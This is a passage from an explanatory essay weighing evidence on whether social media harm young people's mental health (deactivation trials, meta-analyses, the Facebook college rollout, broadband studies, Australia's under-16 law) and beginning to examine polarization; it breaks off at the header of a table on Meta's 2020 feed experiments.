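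The trial also provides a way to check the correlational studies. Allcott and colleagues compared the well-being of heavy and light users in their sample before anyone had left Facebook. Scaled to the amount of use that people later gave up, the gap was 0.23 SD, while the experiment found an effect of 0.09 SD. If the same holds elsewhere, more than half of the usual correlation comes from something other than the short-run effect of using Facebook.

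People who know they have quit may say they feel better because they expect to. To check for this, the researchers asked participants what they thought the study was meant to show. Most thought it had no agenda or weren't sure, and the results were similar among those who thought the team wanted to make Facebook look bad. That is reassuring, but when the researchers asked participants by text message during the trial how they felt day by day, the effects were smaller, at 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero.

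### The larger experiments of 2020

Two years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues asked a far larger sample many of the same questions. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), they worked with Meta to run parallel experiments on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All were American adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. Meta's researchers worked on the study, but the company did not pay the academics, who had the final word on the analysis and the text.

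The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups went through a deactivation, so being asked to quit was less likely to make their answers differ. The experiment measures the effect of the extra five weeks. At the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index.

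Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The figures are the same in the journal version (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). In both experiments, happiness improved most and anxiety least.

The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook result. Taken alone, it has a p-value of 0.016, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time if leaving Instagram had no effect. But the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and a few would probably pass such a test by chance. They had committed in advance to correcting for this and to using a threshold of 0.05. After the correction, the p-value was 0.14 for Instagram, which is above the threshold, and 0.002 for Facebook, which is below it.

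Allcott and colleagues offer several yardsticks for the size of the effects:

- Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in every 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".
- The average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook did 22% as much and leaving Instagram 15%.
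- The control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it. Leaving either platform made up for more than half of that dip.
- Between 2008 and 2022, a similar measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large.

Five weeks away from one app is very different from a whole generation growing up with it, so the last comparison does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the decline.

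Data from participants' phones also show what they did instead. Leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but about three-quarters of that time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. So the Instagram experiment mostly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other phone use. It can't show what would happen if people put their phones away. The phone data also cast some doubt on the 2018 trial, in which people said they had spent less time on other social media.

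Both estimates are below the average of 0.11 SD in seven earlier trials. The estimates from those trials ranged from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Chance can greatly affect the results of trials this small, and journals are more likely to publish striking results.

The researchers also estimated the effects without using the experiment, by comparing different users and by tracking the same users over time. Both methods produced errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. This is a good reason for caution about cohort studies, although the errors might be different among teenagers followed for ten years.

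The experiments also have limits. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. It took place during a tense election, although people more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran its own test, code-named Project Mercury, according to court documents that Haidt and Rausch describe. Meta and the audience-measurement firm Nielsen asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. Meta said in its own summary that those who left reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company called off further work on the grounds that the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had biased the answers. One employee warned that keeping the results quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The study became public in November 2025, through a lawsuit by American school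 districts.

Meta's objection has some merit, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But it applies to every trial of this kind, including those Meta later helped to publish. Haidt and Rausch give no effect sizes for Project Mercury, so it adds little to the larger trials' evidence on how much Facebook affects mental health. It is better evidence of how Meta handled unwelcome results.

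### Why do reviews of the trials disagree?

Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis, which took a weighted average of the results of 27 experiments, found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations from using social media less. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.018 to 0.197. Because this range includes zero, Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermine claims that cutting back would improve young people's mental health.

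Three later meta-analyses found clearer benefits from reducing social media use. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), the one most often contrasted with Ferguson's, combined 32 trials with 5,544 participants. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) looked only at depression and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The largest, a preprint titled *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), covered 35 studies and 7,160 participants.

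| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | 0.09 for all outcomes combined |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety, 0.22 for well-being |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 0.25 for depression |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.36 for well-being |

The length of the break from social media explains much of the difference. Some of Ferguson's studies lasted only a day, or half an hour in a laboratory. People who give up a habit may be restless and irritable at first, so a short trial could pick up withdrawal and miss any later benefit. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the same 27 studies by length in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They found, according to Haidt and Rausch, that trials shorter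 than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, while longer ones improved it by 0.156 SD.

The critics' other explanation is that Ferguson averaged depression and anxiety with looser measures such as loneliness or satisfaction with the day. The blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* reports that the nine field studies in Ferguson's review that measured depression or anxiety show an average benefit of 0.22 SD from cutting back on social media, while the other twelve show a slight harm of 0.03 SD. In line with this, PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on another meta-analysis that found no significant effect of quitting on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

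The largest trials don't fit this explanation well. In 2018 life satisfaction improved more than depression, and in 2020 happiness improved more than depression or anxiety. Burnell and colleagues also found slightly more benefit for well-being than for depression. In Ferguson's data, the trials that didn't measure depression or anxiety included all the single-day trials, so their poor results may be due more to their length than to what they measured.

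The same blog post also argues that Ferguson included two experiments that did not change how long people spent on social media, left out several that found harm, and recorded one clearly positive result as strongly negative. An author of that study agreed with the criticism, but Ferguson stood by the original reading. The blogger is openly hostile, and several of the groups in the analysis contain only three or four trials. But Ferguson's interval only just includes zero, so correcting one or two large errors could change the headline result. The interval is also not evidence that the effect is zero, since it includes Burnell and colleagues' estimate of 0.19 SD for depression.

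The more favourable reviews have weaknesses too. Most of their trials are small, participants know which group they are in, and results vary a lot between trials. The reviews' average effects are roughly three to nine times what the 2020 experiments found. This may be because many of the small trials restricted several apps at once, whereas the 2020 participants left one and moved to others. Small trials may also overstate benefits. The data don't separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly right.

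A recent attempt to repeat one of the most influential small trials failed. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day, and found less loneliness and, among the most depressed students, fewer depressive symptoms. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four new experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and others, with more than 870 young adults. Limits of 30 or 60 minutes a day brought no improvement. But participants had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and in the first three experiments those with a limit cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. The Association for Psychological Science (2026) adds, in *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, that only 10% of them kept under 30 minutes. The experiments show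 that telling people to cut back doesn't work very well, but they are a weak test of how cutting back affects mental health.

Most of these trials took place in rich Western countries. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial meant to fill that gap by asking more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut back for two weeks. *Nature* has agreed in principle to publish the results whatever they are, which removes the usual bias towards striking findings. The team planned to collect data throughout 2026, and no results were public by early December.

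### Who is affected most, and is "small" a fair word?

The strongest effect in the 2020 experiments was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. Their emotional state improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as in any other group of Instagram users. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 improved more than younger people.

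Unhappy people may also gain more from quitting. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues found larger benefits for those who started out less happy or had less of a social life offline. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025), a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, found improvements on all three after three weeks of limiting social media to an hour a day. But the much larger 2020 experiments found no clear difference in benefit between people who started out in better and worse moods, or between heavy and light users. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people post and chat or just scroll, though it's a popular idea that it does. The 2018 trial tested this and found no difference in how much well-being improved.

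Nearly all of this evidence leaves out children. The 2018 and 2020 experiments included only adults, and the participants in Burnell and colleagues' 32 trials were students or adults, with an average age of 23. The public debate is mostly about girls in their early teens, and the evidence on them comes from surveys, cohort studies and studies of the rollout of broadband.

"Small" fairly describes the average effect on an adult who gives up one platform for a few weeks. It less clearly describes the effect on a 12-year-old girl who spends hours a day on several platforms. If even half of the Australian estimate of 11 extra cases in 100 is causal, few parents would call the effect small. Experiences also vary widely. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media hurt their mental health, but 74% of teenagers said it made them feel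 more connected to their friends' lives.

Small average effects can also add up across a population. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if young adults cut back for two weeks and gained 0.22 SD in well-being, the number with probable clinical depression would fall by about a third. The same calculation with the 0.06 SD from the 2020 Facebook experiment gives a fall of about a tenth. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally and that the effect on each person would be the same if everyone cut back together, which none of these trials tested.

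## Can social media explain the decline in young people's mental health?

The trials test what happens when an adult leaves one platform for a few weeks, but the public argument is mostly about whether social media made a whole generation more distressed. To answer that question, we need to know how large the decline in mental health was and where it happened, and to look at what happened to whole communities as well as individuals.

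### How large is the decline, and where did it happen?

Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues based this figure on the Kessler-6, a questionnaire about how often people feel nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless and so on. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) dates the general decline in American teenagers' mental health to about 2012, but notes that teenage suicide deaths started rising around 2008.

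The widest international comparison comes from the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Helliwell and colleagues give these averages for people under 25.

| Region | Rating, 2006–11 | Rating, 2020–25 | Change | Used social media in past month, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 7.54 | 6.73 | −0.81 | 95.5% |
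| UK and Ireland | 7.33 | 6.91 | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Western Europe | 7.31 | 7.00 | −0.31 | 96.0% |
| Latin America | 6.40 | 6.67 | +0.26 | 90.3% |

Young people in the first group used to rate their lives more than a point higher than young Latin Americans, and that gap has almost closed. The ratings of people born before 1981 in the same four countries have changed little. Since 2012, ratings have fallen slightly more among young women than among young men, and these countries are now the only region in the world where young women rate their lives lower than young men do. They are also the only region where the gap between the sexes in worry, sadness and anger has clearly widened.

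In 85 of 136 countries, under-25s were happier in 2023–25 than in 2006–10. But the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all rank between 122nd and 133rd for the change in young people's happiness.

School surveys show a more widespread decline. Haidt and Rausch point to PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Both these results and Gallup's can be true, because PISA covers fewer countries, a single age and a much shorter period. Gallup also interviews only about 1,000 people of all ages per country each year, so its figures for young people in any one country are imprecise.

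Part of the measured decline could come from changes in how people report or record mental illness. The American College Health Association reworded its question about severe depression in 2008, which caused a break in the figures. Braghieri and colleagues adjusted for the break statistically when they estimated a 12-point rise between 2000 and 2019. Hospitals have also changed the codes they use to record why a patient came in. Felton cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that emergency visits for self-harm still rose substantially after accounting for the new codes.

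People may also have become more willing to say that they are depressed. That could inflate survey figures, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in suicides. It also doesn't easily explain the Gallup results, since Gallup asked people how good their lives were without mentioning illness. The decline in the English-speaking countries is probably real, though its exact size depends on the measure.

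### Why trials of quitting can't settle the question

Critics of the theory that social media caused the decline often argue that if it were the main cause, people who quit should feel much better. The trials find only small improvements, so they conclude that other factors must explain most of the decline. Felton lists the psychologist Candice Odgers among these critics.

Felton, a researcher at Baylor University, thinks the argument fails because the trials test a different claim. They measure the effect of quitting, for weeks, by one person. The theory is about the effect of joining, for years, by nearly everyone. (Haidt and Rausch both commented on drafts of Felton's paper, Rausch at length.)

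Joining social media may do more harm than quitting undoes. Felton imagines a teenager called Alice who has used social media heavily since she was young and is in the habit of comparing herself with classmates and influencers. Three weeks away may do little to break this habit, but a teenager who joins for the first time might pick it up within three weeks.

The length of the trial matters for a similar reason. An ideal study would compare 16-year-olds who have used social media for two years with 16-year-olds who have never used it. A typical trial takes people who have used it for two years and compares those who stop for three weeks with those who continue. Three years away might help Alice far more than three weeks. But Felton also allows that the benefit could fade as she got used to life without it.

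Most of the paper is about the third difference, scale. Felton compares someone who quits social media alone to someone who gives up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers, where the other residents' smoke still harms them. Felton stresses that the analogy is not a claim about how harmful social media is. Like the smokers, Alice's friends could go on affecting her after she quits, and Felton describes four ways this could happen.

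- Her friends show her posts on their own phones, so she keeps seeing the material and comparing herself with others.
- Social media makes her friends more anxious or depressed, and their mood spreads to her, for example through long conversations about everyone's problems.
- Her friends do most of their socialising online, so she is left out, and there are fewer chances to meet in person even if she doesn't mind missing the online part. This is one way that users get caught in what economists call a product trap, where people use something because others do.
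- Institutions adapt. If bad news gets shared more, newspapers may publish more of it, and Alice reads the newspaper. This can also work in her favour, for example if public pressure makes companies remove harmful content.

Felton puts the point formally, and a simplified version is easy to follow. Write Y(a, b) for Alice's depression score, where a is 1 if she quits and 0 if she doesn't, and b is the same for everyone else. Then:

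Effect of quitting alone = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Effect of everyone quitting = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Suppose Alice scores 10 when everyone uses social media, 9.5 when she alone quits, and 8 when everyone quits, where lower scores are better. A trial that assigns individuals one by one would find an improvement of 0.5, but the society-wide improvement would be 2. The trial does not measure Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the benefit to someone who has already quit when everyone else quits too.

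There is some evidence that this missing part exists. Felton cites a trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that assigned whole groups of people to leave social media, and calls its evidence of larger effects per person suggestive. However, only about a third of the other group members left. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy of 30 European countries from 2016 to 2024. In that study, using the internet seemed to improve well-being for people whose peers used social media little, and to reduce it increasingly as use among their peers became widespread.

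Felton's argument seems correct, but it only removes an objection to the theory. Felton does not fully endorse the theory and thinks economic problems have plausibly harmed teenagers too. If the argument is right, short trials of individuals can't show whether social media had a small or a large effect on the trend. Yet Haidt and Rausch start from such trials when they calculate that cutting back would reduce depression among young adults by a third.

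### What does 0.060 divided by 0.37 mean?

People who left Facebook in the 2020 experiment felt 0.060 SD better, which is 16% of the 0.37 SD by which young Americans' distress worsened. This does not show that Facebook explains 16% of the decline, and Allcott and colleagues warned against reading their own, similar figure for Instagram in this way.

The 16% changes a lot if the assumptions behind it change, as this table shows.

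| Assumption | Share of the decline |
|---|---|
| Everyone went from no Facebook to Facebook and felt 0.060 SD worse | 16% |
| Only 70% of people use Facebook | 11% |
| 60% of young adults already used it in 2008, and 90% do now | 5% |
| Everyone joined, and the harm is twice as large when everyone uses it | 32% |

The third row uses rounded figures for social media in general. The 0.37 SD change is measured from 2008, when 60% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were already on social media. Any harm they had already suffered is part of the baseline, so social media can explain the later change only through new users, heavier use or more harmful kinds of use.

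The 16% may also be too high because the Facebook effect was smaller among younger adults, the group whose decline needs explaining, and because some participants may have expected to feel better.

The estimate could just as easily be too low, because people who left Facebook mostly moved to other apps, and because the trial left out children and all the spillovers Felton describes.

The two numbers also come from different scales. The trial measured happiness, depression and anxiety, while the Kessler-6 covers six negative feelings, so one SD on the first scale may not equal one SD on the second.

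Even with a perfect estimate of social media's effect, it would be difficult to say how much of the decline it caused. Felton points out that causes can make each other worse. Suppose that social media harmed only people who were short of sleep, and that short sleep harmed only people on social media. Removing either one would then prevent all of the harm, so 100% of it could be attributed to each. Felton knows of no formal method for dividing a trend like this among its causes.

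### When Facebook arrived at a whole college

Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004–06 comes much closer to testing whether social media can explain the decline, because most students joined at around the same time. Braghieri and colleagues, described above, found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD.

The effects also appeared in students' answers about diagnoses, treatment and academic work. After five semesters with access to Facebook, students were about 32% more likely to have a diagnosis of depression, 50% more likely to be in therapy for it and 33% more likely to take antidepressants. The share who said that depression, anxiety or a seasonal disorder had hurt their academic work rose by three percentage points, from 13%.

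Braghieri and colleagues think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus or had credit card debt. Facebook also made students think that their classmates drank more, though students' own reported drinking changed much less. The researchers found little sign that Facebook had instead made students more willing to admit to problems. Students were no more likely to answer the mental health questions than before, and reports of illegal drug use and sexual assault didn't change.

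Dean Eckles, a researcher who used to work for Facebook, gives the most detailed criticism in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The health survey's privacy rules kept Braghieri and colleagues from using the exact date each college got Facebook, so they sorted the colleges into four groups by semester. The first group included Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. Much of the useful comparison is between these two groups, whose students were very different.

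Before Facebook, the gap in mental health between these two groups was about as large as the effect the study found. Subtracting this gap works if, without Facebook, both groups would have worsened by the same number of points. But suppose that poor mental health affected 20% of students at elite colleges and 10% at community colleges, and that both figures grew by half for reasons unrelated to Facebook. The first would rise by 10 points and the second by 5, and the method would wrongly count the 5-point difference as an effect of Facebook.

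Leaving out either the first or the last group makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, and the data are compatible with anything from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could understate the average effect, because it had Facebook for longest and included more students at risk of mental illness. Eckles answered that if those students were at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that the groups' mental health would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

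The study's second test avoids most of this problem by comparing students within the same college at the same time. In early 2006, for example, first-year students at Harvard had had Facebook for one full semester, and final-year students for more than three. This comparison again suggested that longer exposure was worse. It assumes that the gap between older and younger students would otherwise have stayed the same, which is probably a safer assumption than the first test's. Eckles's criticism is a good reason to be less sure of the 0.085, but it doesn't make the whole result look like an accident.

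The study also provides some evidence against Felton's view of spillovers. About 85% of students joined Facebook. If all the harm had fallen on the other 15%, each of them would have had to get worse by 0.57 SD, which Braghieri and colleagues call implausible. They also found that Facebook's arrival at a college increased depression by 0.07 SD, while individuals who left Facebook in the 2018 trial became less depressed by 0.09 SD. If spillovers were large, the effect on a whole college should have been clearly bigger than the effect on individuals. But the two studies took place more than a decade apart, with different people and a very different Facebook, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

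The researchers estimated that Facebook accounted for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. Because the estimate starts before Facebook existed, it avoids the problem of students who had already joined. But it relies on an effect measured in 2004–06. If most of Facebook's harm came soon after it arrived, most of it came before the decline that people have been worrying about since 2012. Social media could explain the later years only if its harm built up over time or later versions were worse.

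### Did faster internet make young people unhappier?

Natural experiments based on the spread of broadband cover later years and more countries. Photos and videos loaded slowly on older connections, so researchers treat the arrival of broadband as a sign that people began spending more time on social media.

Haidt and Rausch summarise studies from five countries. In Germany, Golin found that people rated their own mental health lower after broadband arrived. In Italy, Donati and colleagues found more mental disorders in hospital records, and in Spain, Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found more diagnoses among adolescents, especially girls. In England, McDool and colleagues found lower well-being among children, with the largest effects on those online for more than five hours a day. In the United States, Kyung and colleagues found higher suicide rates. Churchill and Johnson, also studying the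 United States, found more suicidal behaviour among teenagers between 2009 and 2019, which they linked to cyberbullying and poor body image among girls and to lost sleep among boys.

One American study found the opposite. Johnson and Persico linked the spread of broadband between 2000 and 2008 to better physical and mental health and fewer suicides. They think this was mainly because local economies improved, with more businesses, less poverty and lower unemployment.

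These findings can be reconciled because broadband can help a parent find work and also give a child more time on social media. Between 2000 and 2008, few people had smartphones and social media were still new, so the economic benefits may have mattered more. The European study by Ozkok and colleagues fits this explanation. It used differences in local internet speed and found that internet use harmed people born after about 1996 the most, had almost no effect on those now in middle age, and slightly benefited the oldest group.

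Studies in several countries, using hospital records as well as surveys, make it less likely that the harm to young people is a quirk of one data set. But the summary comes from one side of the dispute and gives the direction of each effect without its size. We therefore can't tell from it what share of the decline broadband explains, let alone how much of that share was due to social media.

### Phone bans and Australia's age limit

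Rules that apply to a whole school or country could in principle provide the evidence Felton wants, because friends would have to stop at the same time. Felton argues that if scale matters, such rules should have larger effects than comparable trials of individuals.

School phone bans are a weak version of this test because they cover only the school day, and students can use the same apps afterwards. Haidt and Rausch say that American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on social media, and much of that must be in the evenings and at weekends. If a ban had no effect on depression, that would show little about the effect of using less social media overall. Haidt and Rausch also report that the bans are starting to produce educational benefits, but these are different from improvements in mental health.

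Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on an early evaluation led by the University of Newcastle, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law took effect until three months after.

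More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. About two-thirds of the adolescents had come across an age check, usually one that asked for their age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

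So the law has not yet created a group of teenagers without social media for researchers to study. Even if 15% of under-16s really had stopped using social media, and stopping improved their mental health by 0.2 SD, which is more than the large trials found, the average for the whole age group would improve by only 0.03 SD. A study would need about 17,000 teenagers in each of two groups to detect a difference that small reliably.

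The results might change if platforms enforce the age limit more strictly, and the researchers say the full effects may take years to appear. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are moving towards similar laws, which could eventually give researchers better comparisons. Even if everyone obeyed such a law, social media would still have some effect on under-16s through their older friends and siblings.

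### The dispute over the trend

Haidt and Rausch treat whether social media are safe for adolescents and whether they caused the decline of the 2010s as separate questions. They think social media are clearly unsafe, and they use this to support the claim that social media caused the decline. They argue that social media harm millions of teenagers every year, some directly through bullying and sexual blackmail, so the harm plausibly shows up in national figures. They admit that this does not prove that social media were a major cause.

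They give two more reasons to expect that the trials understate the harm. American teenagers began spending much less time with friends in person well before the pandemic, a change that affects even those without social media accounts. Puberty may also be an especially sensitive period. Research led by Amy Orben, who is often on the other side of this debate, found the strongest links between social media use and poor well-being at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

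Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge by the standard of a civil trial, where the side more likely to be right wins. They say that delaying teenagers' access would do little harm if they are wrong, while allowing it could be a disaster if they are right. This may be a good reason to set an age limit before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't affect how likely it is that social media caused the decline.

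Odgers, by contrast, thinks that distress leads to heavier use rather than the reverse, and Orben and Przybylski found the link too small to justify a change of policy. More recently, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that the reports shared less than 1% of their sources, and differed widely in how accurately they cited them and how open they were about limitations. These differences help to explain why official bodies disagree, but they don't show which of them is right.

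In *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack offers a harsher criticism, calling social media at best a small part of the explanation. But he left the detailed review of Haidt and Rausch's essay to Claude, an AI model that had been given his textbook on well-being. Claude's main objection was that none of the evidence accounts for neuroticism. Not accounting for it is a serious problem for surveys, much less of one for the college study, and not a serious one for randomized trials.

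The review's other main objection, that Haidt and Rausch say almost nothing about housing costs, job prospects or student debt, is stronger. Evidence that social media do harm can't show that they did more harm than these economic pressures, and the college study was designed to filter out the effects of the economy.

Schimmack adds that young men's happiness has fallen nearly as much as young women's, although social media seem to affect women more, and takes this as a sign of other causes. The PISA data weaken this point. In Western Europe, girls who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a point lower than those who use them for less than an hour. Among boys, the gap is almost half a point there and close to zero in the other 35 countries. If social media use causes part of these gaps, we would expect boys' happiness to have fallen where it did, though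 by less than girls'.

Differences between countries are the hardest to explain with a simple version of the theory. About 90% of young Latin Americans use social media, nearly as many as in the United States and Canada, yet they have become happier. Helliwell and colleagues found that young people were slightly less happy in countries where average social media use was higher, but the difference was not significant. They concluded that social media use does not account for the large drops in happiness in the English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The editors of the whole volume, also including Helliwell, put more of the blame on social media and think that heavy use is "an important part of the explanation", though far from all of it.

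Supporters of the theory can reply that, without social media, happiness might have risen even more in the 85 countries. Many of those countries have become richer, and economic growth could have hidden some harm. Worry, sadness and anger, taken together, have also become more common in every region. The reply could be right, but it only shows that the global figures are consistent with the theory, not that they support it.

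Social media probably contributed to the decline in the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, because the trials, the college study and most of the broadband studies point towards harm. The calculations above attribute between about a twentieth and a third of the decline to social media, but they depend on untested assumptions, so the true share could lie outside that range. Something besides the spread of social media must explain why young people's happiness fell so much more in Canada than in Mexico.

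## Has social media made politics more polarized?

As with the decline in mental health, social media spread during part of the rise in political polarization, and trials find small effects on individuals. But the rise in polarization began much earlier than the decline in mental health, and many of the political experiments keep people on a platform and change what they see there.

Most of the research is about affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the opposing party, rather than issue polarization, which is how far apart their opinions are on matters such as taxes or immigration. Two voters can agree on most policies and still despise each other's party.

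### How researchers measure dislike of the other party

Surveys usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45, and affective polarization is the average of these gaps. For countries with several parties, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro) averages each person's ratings of the other parties, giving more weight to parties with more supporters.

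In the United States, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. That is an increase of 1.08 standard deviations, based on the spread of answers in 1978. Ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points a decade, slightly more than the gap grew, so Americans did not come to like their own party more.

The feeling thermometer is a crude measure. Two versions of the question in the same American surveys gave trends that differed by 1.2 points a decade, and someone who rates a party at 20 may be thinking of its politicians rather than neighbours who vote for it. But answers to other questions show the same trend. In 1960, about 5% of Americans in each party said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, nearly half of Republicans and over 30% of Democrats said they would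 be unhappy, though the wording of the question had changed.

### Did the rise begin before social media?

The American gap was already widening before 2000, so social media can't have started the rise. But Boxell and colleagues fitted separate trends to the two periods and found that the gap grew by 2.8 points a decade before 2000 and 9.3 points a decade after. By those figures, about three-quarters of the rise between 1978 and 2020 came after 2000. They had only five American surveys from the later period, which is too few to show whether the acceleration began before or after Facebook opened in 2004.

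The table gives the change in points per decade for six of the twelve countries they studied.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Polarization fell in half of these twelve countries over the whole period, although all of them adopted the same platforms. People who doubt that social media polarize often cite this, but much of the fall happened before social media existed. After 2000, polarization trended upward everywhere except Britain and Germany. Most countries have only three to six surveys from those years, however, and only the American rise and the German fall are clearly more than chance. The international record is therefore evidence against the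 idea that social media sharply polarize every country they reach. It is compatible with a modest polarizing effect in most countries, or a strong one where the parties were already drifting apart.

Boxell and colleagues also checked which other trends accompanied polarization. Polarization rose faster in countries whose political elites moved further apart, but not in countries where online news use grew more. With only twelve countries, this evidence is only suggestive, and politicians may have moved apart because their voters did.

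The same economists compared age groups within the United States in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017). They combined nine measures into an index, including the thermometer gap and the share of people who voted for the same party in presidential and House elections. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among adults under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger group. The pattern held when they extended the data to 2016, according to Brown University (2017). The journal version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), concludes that the internet explains a small share of the recent growth in polarization.

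This is probably the best evidence that social media were not the main cause up to 2016. It is weaker evidence about the internet as a whole, because older people's access grew about as fast as younger people's until 2008 and faster after that. Young people who become more partisan online may also win over their parents, or push politicians and television channels towards more extreme positions that then polarize people who have never been online. Boxell and colleagues accept this in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but reply that such indirect effects would have to be quite large, relative to the direct effect, for the internet to be the main cause.

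Other research suggests that digital media have increased polarization. Lelkes and colleagues used differences between American states' laws on laying cables, which affected who got broadband, and argued that the new media were making existing tensions worse. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies link digital media to more polarization. But we can learn little about the size of the effect from a count of studies, and the experiments are more useful for estimating it.

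### What happened when Meta changed people's feeds?

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta worked with outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, to change what consenting users saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the designs and results. Michael Wagner, whose job was to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

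Three of the experiments changed the feed. One showed the newest posts first instead of ranking them, another removed all reshared posts, and the third showed people fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. For the reshare experiment, Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to answer surveys and share data on their activity. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of separate experiments, described above, in which people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than a control group.

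| Change | Effect on what people saw | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
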